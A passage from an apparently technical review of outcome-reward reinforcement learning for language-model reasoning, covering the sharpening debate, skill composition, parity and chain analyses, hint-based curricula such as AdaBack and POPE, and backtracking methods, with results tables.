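- Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints on school mathematics. Its success rate rose both on the first attempt (from 58.0% to 61.3%) and within 256 attempts (from 94.5% to 96.9%).

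Bangera and Gupta still describe their result as sharpening, partly because the model could already solve nearly all the problems given enough attempts. Others treat a similar rise as evidence of new ability. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable during training. Training only on the hardest group of problems also raised the share solved within 256 attempts above the base model's.

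However, a model that fails 256 times in a row may still be able to solve the problem. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, it will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. Training that raises this success rate to 50% makes a rare behaviour reliable, as the 1/α formula allows. For the user, it also adds an ability the model lacked in practice. Much of the dispute is about which description to use, but that choice matters less than whether the base model's success rate is one in a thousand or one in 10^15.

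### New skills from combinations of old ones

Training on outcome rewards might also get a model past the barrier by teaching it to combine skills it already has. A model that can apply each of two operations may almost never apply one to the result of the other until it is rewarded for doing so. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with string transformations in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* and concluded that models learn new skills through reinforcement learning by combining old ones.

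Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers know exactly what the base model has seen. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a transformer first learned chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols and was then trained with a reward for only the final answer. After this training, it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts helped at first but then stopped improving it.

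*OMEGA* (2025) reports much less success in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised accuracy on them above 69%, but in almost all cases the models still failed on problems that required two of the skills together. Accuracy on problems that needed a new kind of strategy stayed near zero in most settings. The results show that practising skills separately does not automatically teach a model to combine them. Training never rewarded solving the combined problems, so the experiments did not test whether such rewards would work.

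Another experiment suggests that outcome rewards may teach a model to combine skills only if it has already had some practice combining them. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next problem. When supervised training included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five. When it included only single problems, the same reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part. The paper notes that this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. The results may differ because the models combined skills at different rates before reinforcement learning began.

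In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it got every move in a puzzle right. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly sharpened the model, strengthening correct moves it already preferred. On hard ones, the model sometimes appeared to discover correct moves that had been almost absent before.

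Models with more pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning, as expected if the base model's success rate controls how quickly learning can start. But on hard puzzles, training also reinforced some wrong moves. For the larger models, the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts barely changed while success on the first attempt kept rising.

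## When a final-answer reward teaches the missing steps

A reward for the final answer strengthens every step of a successful attempt, including lucky guesses and mistakes that cancel each other out. Training can still find a good method if sound steps turn up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. Researchers have worked out when that happens for a few tasks simple enough to analyse completely.

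### Finding the end of a chain

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives a transformer a starting point and the links of two separate chains, each with n points, in scrambled order. The model has to find the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. For example, if the starting point is 7 and its chain ends with the links 7→2, 2→9 and 9→4, the answer is 4. The model can write any number of points, and the attempt ends when it writes the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 for the right endpoint and 0 for the wrong one, so guessing succeeds half the time.

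No transformer of fixed depth can answer reliably in one step once the chains are long enough. Its fixed number of layers limits it to a fixed number of rounds of computation, however many links it has to follow. A transformer that could answer reliably for chains of any length could also track the result of a long series of shuffles of five objects. The proof assumes that circuits of fixed depth cannot do this, which is widely believed but unproven. Adding intermediate steps doesn't help if their number stays fixed as the chains grow.

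A single layer is enough if the model takes enough steps. At each step, it attends to the link that leaves the current point and writes the point at the other end. But the reward does not require this direct method. A model that usually steps backward, sometimes forward and almost never to the other chain will wander for a very long time but still finish at the right end.

### Why training favours the direct route

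In the analysis, the untrained model is slightly more likely to step forward than backward, and it has a substantial chance of jumping to an unrelated point. After a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so its chance of success falls to 50%.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model never steps backward. At each step, it moves forward with probability 80% and otherwise jumps. From k steps away, it reaches the end without a jump with probability 0.8^k, so its success rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^k. The table shows the effect of training that raises the forward probability by one percentage point.

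| Steps to the end | Success at 80% forward | Success at 81% forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 75.6% | 76.6% |
| 50 | 50.0007% | 50.0013% |

When the model starts close to the end, a slight improvement makes it succeed noticeably more often, and policy gradient can learn from that difference. When it starts 50 steps away, almost every attempt includes a jump, so the same improvement barely changes its success rate.

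Wandering also lowers the expected reward at this stage, because every extra step adds another chance of a jump. Training therefore reduces backward steps as well as jumps, and the model ends up walking straight along the chain even though the reward does not depend on the number of steps.

What the model learns near the end of the chain also works far from it, because the operation is the same at every point. Ran-Milo and colleagues start from weights that treat all the points alike and prove that training preserves this symmetry. When the model gets better at the last three links, it therefore also gets better at the first three. A task that needed a different operation at each step would not get this benefit.

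### Simplicity mass

Ran-Milo and colleagues measure the share of easy examples in the training data using the *s-simplicity mass*, the proportion of examples that start within s steps of the end of their chain. If a tenth of the examples start at most three steps from the end, the 3-simplicity mass is 0.1.

Suppose this mass is c for some distance s that stays fixed as the chains grow. Training time proportional to n²/(cε²) is then enough for every step to go forward with probability at least 1 − ε from any starting point, including ones much farther from the end than any in training. If only one example in a hundred is easy, the bound is a hundred times larger than if all are. The theorem also requires all the other examples to be very long, but the researchers think this condition comes from their method of proof, and training succeeded without it in their experiments.

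If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of n from the end, say a tenth of the chain, the distribution of the model's attempts barely changes until the training time is exponential in n. Neither result covers the cases in between, such as when all examples start about √n steps from the end.

The theorems describe a one-layer transformer with simplified attention and some of its weights fixed, trained on exact averages. The researchers dropped most of these simplifications in experiments with chains of up to 12 points. When the starting points were spread evenly along 12-point chains, the trained model solved 99.3% of the test examples and walked straight to the end on 94.2%. A model trained only on starts within four steps of the end solved every test example by the direct route, including those that took 11 steps.

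### Easy and hard equations for language models

Ran-Milo and colleagues then tested two ordinary language models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on a harder kind of chain. Each problem lists equations for 15 variables in scrambled order, such as "x₈ is x₁₂ plus x₁₄ minus 1", with all arithmetic modulo 2, so every value is 0 or 1. The model has to find the value of one variable. A problem's level depends on the longest path of equations leading to that variable, which has 14 links at level 15. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format.

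The table gives accuracy on level-15 problems after 800 training updates.

| Training problems | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| Even mix of all levels up to 15 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Even mix of all levels up to 10 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Models that practised only the problems on the test did little better than a coin toss, while those that practised problems of up to level 10 solved over 90% of the test problems without having seen any of them in training.

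To test whether the gain came only from the mixture's greater variety, the researchers trained Qwen on two mixtures of three levels each, with level 15 making up a third of both. Accuracy was 96.8% with levels 5, 10 and 15, and 52.9% with levels 13, 14 and 15. So the easy problems matter, and variety alone does not help. Hard problems matter too, because training only on very simple ones did not prepare the models for level 15 either. That differs from the 12-point chains, where four-step examples were enough.

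How easy a problem is depends on the base model. In another experiment, a small transformer was pretrained on worked solutions to problems with up to ten arithmetic operations, then tested on problems with 20. It solved 43% of the test problems within 128 attempts after further training on 20-operation problems alone, and 85% after further training on an even mix of problems with 10 to 20 operations. The easiest problems in that mix were at the limit of what pretraining had covered.

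### The task-advantage ratio

Chain identification repeats one operation, but many problems need different operations in a particular order. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) study when a final-answer reward can teach that order. In their setup, a language model already has a fixed set of skills, each of which writes one token. Training changes only how likely the model is to use each skill at each step.

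The *task-advantage ratio* of a skill at a given step is the probability of final success if the model uses the skill there, divided by the probability of success if it does not. Training on successful attempts changes the skill's score, on average, in proportion to

P(skill | success) × (1 − P(skill)) × (1 − 1/ratio).

The first two factors are never negative, so the skill becomes more likely when the ratio is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1. The whole product equals P(skill | success) − P(skill), which is how much more common the skill is among successes than among all attempts.

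A ratio above 1 means that the skill helps the current model, but it may still be the wrong skill. Barzilai and colleagues show this with a two-step example. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits, each 1 or 2. The checker accepts 11 after either prompt but accepts 22 only after prompt 1. Always writing 11 therefore succeeds every time, while always writing 22 succeeds half the time.

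Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p at each step, whatever the prompt. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds when the second is also 1, which has probability p. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds only when the second is also 2 and the prompt is the right one, which has probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio for writing 1 is therefore 2p/(1 − p), which is above 1 only when p is more than 1/3.

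| Initial probability of writing 1 | Success if the first digit is 1 | Success if the first digit is 2 | Ratio for writing 1 | Success rate after long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2 | 100% |
| 25% | 25% | 37.5% | 0.67 | 50% |

The weaker model writes the right answer, 11, on one attempt in 16, and the checker accepts it every time. But 22 earns rewards more often, so training makes 11 steadily rarer. The success rate still climbs from 34% to 50%, so someone watching only the rewards would think training was working.

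This trap is easy to remove, however. At p = 25%, ten of every eleven successes come from prompt 1, where both answers pass. If the trainer retried each prompt until an attempt succeeded, half of the successes would come from prompt 2, where only the answer 11 passes. The digit 1 would then make up 55% of the digits in successful attempts instead of 18%, and training would move towards 11. The paper's description of training includes such retries, but its proof uses the pooled successes. A model that could choose different skills for different prompts would also avoid the trap. The example proves that a poor base model can lead training to the wrong composition, but not that this happens often.

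### Updates, attempts and recoverable mistakes

Barzilai and colleagues also prove a positive result. Suppose that at every step the right skill has a ratio of at least 1 + α and every wrong skill has a ratio below 1, and that this stays true as the right skills become more likely. For a fixed target accuracy and a fixed minimum starting probability of each right skill, the number of updates needed grows like (1 + 1/α) × S², where S is the number of steps, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

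The condition holds when a mistake lowers the chance of success but doesn't rule it out. Suppose each wrong step multiplies the chance of success by λ, so an attempt with three wrong steps passes with probability λ³. The right skill then has a ratio of 1/λ at every step, however long the chain is. With λ = 0.5, the ratio is 2 and α is 1.

The number of updates grows quadratically, though, and each update uses a batch of successful attempts. The batch size in the theorem also grows roughly like S², so the number of successful attempts grows like S⁴. Each success can take many attempts to find. If the base model chooses the right skill half the time and λ is 0.5, an attempt with 100 steps passes with probability 0.75^100, or about once in three trillion attempts. If λ is 0.9, it passes about once in 169. The ratio is then only 1.11 and the bound on updates is five times higher, but that increase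 is small compared with the increase in successes.

The silent lock is the extreme case. A wrong dial always means failure, so the ratio for the right position is infinite and the bound on updates is at its lowest, but successes are still just as rare. The task-advantage ratio predicts which way training will go once there are successes to learn from, but not how long they will take to find.

Parity has the opposite problem, since successes are plentiful but contain almost no information about which steps were right. Barzilai and colleagues treat it as a scan along d bits, in which the model decides at each bit whether to include it in the count. The answer is always right if every decision is right, and right half the time otherwise. When decisions are random, a right decision at one bit makes a correct answer 1 + 1/2^(d−1) times as likely as a wrong decision there would. For 20 bits, that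 is an increase of about two millionths. The bound on training time is therefore exponential in d.

The ratio also depends on the base model. If the model already makes each decision correctly 90% of the time, the ratio for 50 bits is about 1.006, compared with about 1 + 2 × 10^-15 if it decides at random. An advantage of 0.6% is small, but training can use it.

Barzilai and colleagues argue that ordinary reasoning problems are more like problems with recoverable mistakes than like parity, because language models often reach correct answers despite some faulty steps. That is plausible, but a final-answer reward also does little to discourage a faulty step if the model often recovers from it.

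### Parity with a few worked solutions in pretraining

Pretraining on a few worked solutions can give a model the advantage that parity otherwise lacks. Tsilivis and colleagues trained models that went from chance to 100% on the parity of 50 bits, and they explain why a final-answer reward was enough. In their pretraining data, a share p of the examples gave the running parity after every bit, and the rest gave only the final answer.

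A model trained to predict the next token learns to reproduce this mixture. As with hidden parity, it easily learns the running parities but not the short answers, so it guesses those. With p = 25%, it writes a correct worked solution a quarter of the time and guesses otherwise, for an accuracy of 62.5%.

Users often run a model with *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely next token. Accuracy then depends on whether p is above one third. A worked solution always begins with the first input bit, and a short answer matches that bit half the time. After writing that bit, the model therefore assigns probability 2p/(1 + p) to continuing with a worked solution. When p is below one third, this probability is less than half, so greedy decoding stops after one token and is right only by chance. Transformers trained on 25 bits went from chance to near-perfect accuracy at about this threshold.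 For 50 bits and p = 25%, greedy accuracy remained at chance after more than ten million training sequences.

Reinforcement learning raises the share of worked solutions in the mixture. If training keeps only the successful attempts, it keeps all the worked solutions but only half the guesses, so the odds of a worked solution double in each round. One round raises the share from 25% to 40%, which is past the threshold. Passing the threshold takes six rounds from a starting share of 1%, and 19 from one in a million. The answers also grow from one token to 50, because the long ones are right more often.

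Starting a worked solution always leads to success and guessing succeeds half the time, so the task-advantage ratio is 2. It stays at 2 for any number of bits, because pretraining has turned 50 separate decisions into a single choice between showing the steps and guessing.

The harder part is learning correct worked solutions to begin with. The theorem guarantees that the model learns them in polynomial time only if their share of the training data is not exponentially small. When Tsilivis and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning too early, the model's answers sometimes got longer without becoming correct.

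The theorem's reward accepts a worked solution only if every token is right, so it is not strictly an outcome reward. The experiments also used a reward for the final token alone. GRPO worked with this reward, but one simpler method became unstable when attempts were sampled with a lot of randomness. That method learned only from successful attempts, and under this reward those can include faulty chains that end in the right answer.

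### Multiplication and school mathematics

Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same pattern in small transformers that learned to multiply. Guessing the product of two five-digit numbers without working almost never succeeds, so nearly every correct answer includes the full working. When a quarter of the pretraining examples had worked solutions, greedy accuracy was close to zero after pretraining but rose rapidly with reinforcement learning. When the numbers had seven digits and only 10% of the examples had worked solutions, the models did not learn the working during pretraining in any of three runs, so reinforcement learning had no working to reinforce.

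These results bear on the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities. The models got almost no products right under greedy decoding before reinforcement learning, and nearly all of them right afterwards. But some of the models could already multiply correctly on about a quarter of their attempts when sampled repeatedly before that training.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which included the working. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model trained on the working for every problem, even when fine-tuning had lasted only one pass through the data. Accuracy kept rising, but the solutions no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The later gains probably came from Llama's original pretraining, so only the early rise is good evidence that reinforcement learning amplified the worked solutions.

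### A reward that scores intermediate tokens

Lyu and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning can learn parity in one update, but their reward scores every intermediate token, so the result is an example of process supervision and not another success for outcome rewards. Their analysis also credits each step only with its own score and ignores its effect on later steps. They prove the same result for two other functions of a hidden subset of bits, which check whether all of the bits are 1 and whether at least one is.

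The speed comes from how the scores are calculated, not from reinforcement learning itself. If the reward compares each step with the correct solution for the original input, instead of judging it by what the model has just written, reinforcement learning can also become a step-by-step process.

Lyu and colleagues prove the same kind of bound on the gradient for a reward on the final answer alone as for ordinary training on parity. The bound is an average over all possible targets for one fixed setting of the weights. Pretraining on worked solutions fits the weights to the actual target, so that average no longer describes the model, and the bound does not contradict the success of Tsilivis and colleagues.

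### How much a right step has to help

A final-answer reward can teach a step only if taking that step raises the current model's chance of success. The table shows the effect of one choice in several of these examples.

| Task and current model | Success after the right choice | Success after a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20-dial silent lock, random settings | 1 in 524,288 | 0 |
| Parity scan of 20 bits, random decisions | 50.0001% | 50% |
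| Chain, 50 steps from the end, 80% forward | 50.0009% | 50% |
| Chain, 3 steps from the end, 80% forward | 82% | 50% |
| Two digits, 25% chance of writing 1 | 25% | 37.5% |
| Parity of 50 bits, after pretraining with some worked solutions | 100% | 50% |

The increase also has to be large enough to detect. On the lock, a single success is conclusive, and finding one takes about a million random attempts. In the parity scan, half of all attempts succeed by chance, and detecting the extra successes from one right decision would take roughly a trillion attempts. The missing steps are therefore harder to learn when the answer is yes or no than when it is almost impossible to guess.

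The task and its length don't determine these numbers on their own, since the two chain rows differ only in the starting point, and pretraining made 50 bits of parity easier than 20. Barzilai and colleagues leave open how to measure the advantage in a real language model. A trainer could estimate it for a single step by sampling many continuations with and without that step, as researchers already do to turn outcome rewards into step labels.

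## Showing part of a solution, and teaching a model to backtrack

If someone sets the first 19 dials of the silent lock correctly, the learner can use the reward for opening it to find the last setting in at most two pulls. The learner can then start with 18 dials set and search for the 19th, using what it learned about the 20th. Working back to the first dial this way takes at most 40 pulls instead of up to a million.

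A *reverse curriculum* starts training near the end of a solution and moves the starting point backwards. It requires someone who knows the solution, and for a single lock that person could just give the learner the card. The method is more useful when the learner practises on problems with known solutions and then has to solve new ones.

In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), Amani, Lotfi and colleagues trace the idea to game-playing programs, including one that Salimans and Chen trained in 2018 to play Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration. But in an early test with language models in 2024, Havrilla and colleagues tried moving the starting point back and gained almost nothing.

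### AdaBack and the shrinking hint

Amani and colleagues propose AdaBack (adaptive backtracking), which adjusts the hint separately for each problem. "Backtracking" here means moving the starting point back, not having the model retrace its own steps.

Suppose a known solution has 200 tokens. The training program draws a random fraction, say 60%, shows the model the first 120 tokens and has it finish the solution several times. If the average reward reaches 0.5, meaning about half the attempts are right, the next fraction is drawn from between 0 and 60%. If not, it is drawn from between 60% and the current upper limit, which starts at 100%. The upper limit never rises, so the model never sees more of a solution than it saw at its last success. One time in ten, the model gets no hint, because it won't have hints when it is used.

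To show that this can work where other training fails, the researchers designed a task called *chain of parities*. The model reads a string of L bits and writes L pairs of bits. It can choose the first bit of each pair freely. The second must be the parity of three bits: the first bit of the pair, the corresponding input bit and the last bit of the previous pair. For the input 101, one valid answer is 01, 10, 10. In the second pair, the first bit is 1, the input bit is 0 and the previous pair ended in 1. Those three bits include an even number of ones, so the pair ends in 0.

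A model that knows the format but not the rule gets each pair right half the time. With 16 pairs, it gets the whole answer right once in 65,536 attempts, which is too rare for ordinary reinforcement learning.

Supervised training on worked solutions fails for a different reason, which is that the model has to learn which three earlier entries determine each checked bit. According to the theory that Amani and colleagues cite, gradient training of a fixed-size network needs on the order of L² examples to learn a parity of three bits, but only on the order of L for a parity of two. With roughly L examples, the model learns the format but not the rule, so reinforcement learning still starts with a success rate of one in 65,536. As with hidden parity, the obstacle is computation, since linear algebra could find the rule from a few dozen examples.

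Now suppose training shows the model everything except the last pair. The model succeeds half the time, and the reward for the whole answer now depends on one step. Either value of the free bit can lead to success, but the two values require opposite final bits. The free bit must therefore be one of the three entries that matter, which leaves a parity of only two entries to find. Once the model has learned the last pair, training hides the last two. Only the newly hidden pair is uncertain, so the success rate is again about one half. The model therefore needs sixteen searches with even odds instead of one search with a 1 in 65,536 chance of success.

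This argument is informal because it treats each parity as a separate learning problem, so the main evidence is an experiment. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, 1,024 worked solutions with 16 pairs each. After supervised training, AdaBack taught it the task in under 700 updates. Ordinary reinforcement learning from the same start never earned more than the small reward for correct formatting. An older method called R3 also reveals parts of solutions, but it mixes long and short hints from the beginning. It reached an average reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 updates, so the order of the hints greatly affected speed.

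### Results on mathematics

The gains on ordinary mathematics are smaller. The table gives test accuracy for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. All the models first had supervised training on worked solutions, then reinforcement learning with or without AdaBack's hints.

| Test | 1B, no hints | 1B, AdaBack | 3B, no hints | 3B, AdaBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 36.7% | 43.2% | 72.7% | 70.7% |
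| MATH (competition problems) | 7.4% | 9.5% | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| DeepScaleR (harder problems) | 7.1% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 12.5% |
| GSM8k with numbers in base 7 | 14.4% | 24.5% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| GSM8k, two problems joined | 6.9% | 11.3% | 42.7% | 42.2% |

In a separate comparison on GSM8k, R3 beat AdaBack by up to 2.3 points, which Amani and colleagues consider small relative to the usual variation in reinforcement learning. Six of the ten differences in the table are larger than 2.3 points, and all six are gains. The largest gain is on base-7 arithmetic, which the models had probably not practised in pretraining.

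Hints did not help when ordinary reinforcement learning already solved nearly all the training problems within a few hundred updates. On GSM8k, the 1-billion-parameter model trained with AdaBack still outperformed the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning when both had many attempts per problem. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that the base model limits what outcome rewards can teach, because the hints add information from outside the model.

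### POPE: hints for problems the model almost never solves

In *POPE* (Privileged On-Policy Exploration), Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) use a fixed hint instead of a shrinking one. They collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, had failed in all of 128 long attempts. For each problem, they tried several beginnings of a human-written solution and kept as the hint the shortest one that led to at least one success. If none did, they used a random beginning shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without the hint, rewarding only the final answer.

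The table shows success on 256 of these hard training problems, without hints, and on HMMT 2025, a competition outside the training set.

| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | HMMT, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary, with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
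| POPE, with 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

The starting model still solved a few of the problems, so "hard" here means very unlikely to be solved, not impossible. That explains how ordinary reinforcement learning could make so much progress on its own. When training used only hard problems, hints added two points on the first attempt and almost ten within 16 attempts.

Hints made a much bigger difference once training included easy problems. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on problems that already bring rewards at the expense of those that do not. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that easier problems help, but their easier problems were shorter versions of the same task. In a small experiment that paired one hard problem with one easy one, a closely related easy problem slightly sped up early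 training, while an unrelated one severely slowed progress on the hard problem.

Practice with hints can help a model solve problems without them, even though the model would almost never write the same beginning itself. The researchers explain this by noting that reasoning models often restate, check and revise earlier steps. They argue that when a model does this with a hint, it goes through reasoning it could also have reached alone. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to any part of the hint. It then did better on problems with hints and worse on the same problems without them, as the explanation predicts.

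### Why imitating the solutions first reduced exploration

The simplest way to use human solutions is to train the model to imitate them before starting reinforcement learning, but this worked badly on the same hard problems. Training on full human solutions gave a success rate of 2.0% on the first attempt and 12.4% within 16 attempts. Training on the same short beginnings as POPE, followed by the model's own successful completions, gave 5.1% and 24.5%. (It is unclear from the paper whether these figures include the reinforcement learning stage.) Imitating full solutions also lowered the model's success rate on another competition, AIME 2025, from 48% to 34%.

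The cause appears to be a loss of variety. After several passes through a small set of solutions, the model memorised them, and its next-token probabilities concentrated on a few choices. Its repeated attempts then began in nearly the same way, so it rarely found solutions that depended on an unusual beginning. Stopping the imitation earlier avoided memorisation but left the model unable to write reliably in either its own style or the human one. When Qu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning after the milder version, variety stayed low and the model solved fewer of the hard problems than with POPE.

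Imitation makes the human-written text more likely, whereas POPE uses the same text only to choose a starting point and rewards what the model writes next.

### A correct solution in an unhelpful order

Worked solutions can fail to teach a model a task even when they are plentiful and every step is correct. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) showed this on a star-shaped graph, in which several arms of equal length lead out from a centre. The model gets the links in scrambled order, along with the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the centre to the goal.

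With teacher forcing, the model is always shown the correct path so far, so it quickly learns to find every point after the first by looking up the link that leaves the previous one. Only the first point is hard, because the model has to know which arm contains the goal. It could find out by tracing the links back from the goal, but the worked solution gives the first point without showing any of those steps.

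Models trained on 200,000 such graphs fitted the training data perfectly, but they solved only about 1/d of new graphs with d arms, the same rate as guessing an arm. This happened with transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and with Mamba, a different architecture. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first point, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions.

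Writing the path backwards, from the goal to the centre, solved the problem even for small models trained from scratch. The solution contained the same points, but each one could now be found from the previous one with a single lookup. AdaBack's hints would help little with the original version, because even the shortest useful hint would reveal the first point.

### Solutions that leave out the search

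For many problems, no ordering makes every step predictable, because even an expert has to try something before knowing whether it works. *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025) gives the example of proving that no positive whole numbers a, b and c without common factors satisfy a² + b² = 6c². A natural first idea is to compare remainders after division by 2, but this gives no contradiction because a and b could both be odd. Dividing by 3 instead works, and a textbook would show only this second attempt. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, and a and b are not both divisible by 3, so the left side leaves 1 or 2 while the right side leaves 0.

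Such polished solutions give no guidance after a mistake, and the paper uses a version of hidden parity to show how harmful this can be. The input has 40 bits, 20 of them secret. The worked solution starts with the parity of all 20 secret bits, and each later step cancels one of them until four remain. The answer is the parity of those four.

With teacher forcing, the model quickly learns the cancelling steps, since each depends on only two entries. It can't learn the first step, so it guesses. When it writes its own working, a wrong guess carries through to the end, so the final answer is right only half the time. The model could instead compute the answer from the four remaining bits, a far easier parity to learn. But the supplied working already predicts every training answer, so training does little to push the model towards that rule.

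### The diligent learner

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a *diligent learner*, which learns to search as well as to continue a solution. It writes steps until the solution is complete or too long. If the attempt fails, it returns to an earlier step and tries something else. They prove that it learns efficiently under these conditions:

- A *validator* can reliably tell whether a complete chain of steps is valid and ends in a correct answer.
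- From any partial solution that can still lead to a correct one, the model can learn to write a good next step with probability at least γ. This probability stays fixed however long the solution is.
- After a long enough failed attempt, the model can learn to identify the last point from which success was still possible.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and a solution has 20 steps. Without backtracking, an attempt succeeds about once in a million tries. If the model always backtracks to exactly the right point, it needs two tries per step on average, so it reaches about 20 dead ends. It can go back too few steps some of the time, but it must seldom go back too many, because that throws away correct work.

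The last condition assumes a lot, though the paper presents the last two as mild. In the silent lock, a learner can set each dial correctly half the time, and pulling the handle is a perfect validator. But a failed pull doesn't reveal which dial was the first wrong one, so the learner doesn't know where to return. The condition is more plausible in mathematics, where how an attempt fails often shows what was wrong with it.

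γ may also not be fixed, and if it falls as the steps go on, each later step leads to more dead ends. *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) measured γ on logic circuits that the model had to reconstruct step by step, with each step harder than the last. For small language models, γ fell faster than linearly as the depth increased. For frontier models, it fell less.

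### Training on dead ends

Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, turned the theory into a training method called Pyligent. The model first learns from worked solutions. It then explores from various points along them, starting near the end, while an exact checker marks each continuation. The method turns these attempts into training examples of three actions: continue, finish, or return to a numbered earlier step. In some versions, the checker also adds a short note on why the abandoned branch failed, so the model is less likely to repeat the mistake.

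The clearest test of Pyligent uses a maze-like graph in which the model is shown only the moves available from its current position. A legal move may lead to a dead end several steps later. The table compares Pyligent with supervised training on the worked solutions alone.

| Task | Worked solutions only | Pyligent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
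| 4×4 Sudoku, hardest puzzles | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks) | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The hidden graph almost forces a model to backtrack, so a large gap is unsurprising there. In Blocksworld, Pyligent alone solved nearly 700 tasks, but backtracking contributed to only about 11% of them. Most of the improvement probably came from the extra examples of valid moves. The paper's abstract gives the Blocksworld gain as 13 points, but its results table gives 21. In Sudoku, more training on failed branches usually improved the choice of which step to return to, but the iteratively trained models solved fewer puzzles.

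Beresnev and colleagues did not compare their method with reinforcement learning on outcomes, which also exposes a model to its own mistakes. Wei and Kim (2026) analysed this kind of reinforcement learning mathematically in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*. In their graph, a fork leads to W branches. Each branch passes through K pairs of points and ends at a possible target. L parallel links join the two points in each pair. The model chooses its next move based only on its last one, and does not know which branch leads to the target.

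Training on shortest paths teaches the model to keep going forward. These paths contain no backward moves, so training doesn't change how the model behaves when returning from a dead end. At one end of each pair, only one of the L + 1 available links continues the retreat, and the rest lead back towards the dead end. If the trained model takes one of those, it goes all the way to the dead end again.

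For W = K = 15 and L = 5, the recurrence in the paper implies that a model trained to imitate perfect solutions takes about 30 trillion moves on average to leave a single wrong branch. The untrained model, which picks links at random, would find the target in at most about 52,000 moves. Reinforcement learning with a reward for reaching the target, minus a penalty for each move, teaches the imitation-trained model to leave a dead end without turning round. It then needs about 900 moves in all to find the target.

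This exponential gap is in how long the trained model takes to run, not in how many training examples it needs. The gap also depends on the model having no memory. If a program stops the model from using the same link in the same direction twice, the gap shrinks to about a factor of L. A real language model can read its earlier steps, which gives it some of the same protection. Wei and Kim also prove that supervised training works well when the examples come from the model trained by reinforcement learning, because those examples include dead ends and the steps back out of them.

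### What each method still needs

The methods differ in what they require during training and in whether the trained model still needs help.

| Method | Worked solutions | Checks during training | Help in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBack | One for every training problem | The finished result | None |
| POPE | One for each hard problem, of which the model sees only the beginning | The final answer | None |
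| Diligent learner | Polished solutions | Whether a complete chain is valid | The validator |
| Pyligent | Polished solutions | Every step, by an exact program | A program that carries out the returns |
| Wei and Kim's reinforcement learning | None | Whether the model reached the target, and in how many moves | A signal at the target |

AdaBack and POPE need no step labels, but someone must already have solved the training problems. Pyligent also needs solutions, along with a way to check individual steps, which is easy in Sudoku and much harder in ordinary prose. Wei and Kim's learner needs neither because pretraining has taught it the map, and its random wandering reaches the target often enough to earn rewards.

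## Step labels against final-answer labels in mathematics

Researchers can compare the two kinds of feedback directly in mathematics, because a program can check a final answer and a person can check each step. Some experiments train the model that solves the problems. Others keep that model fixed and train a second model to pick the best of its solutions. Feedback that works well for picking solutions can work badly for training the solver, because training changes the solutions until they score well.

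### Similar answers, different reasoning

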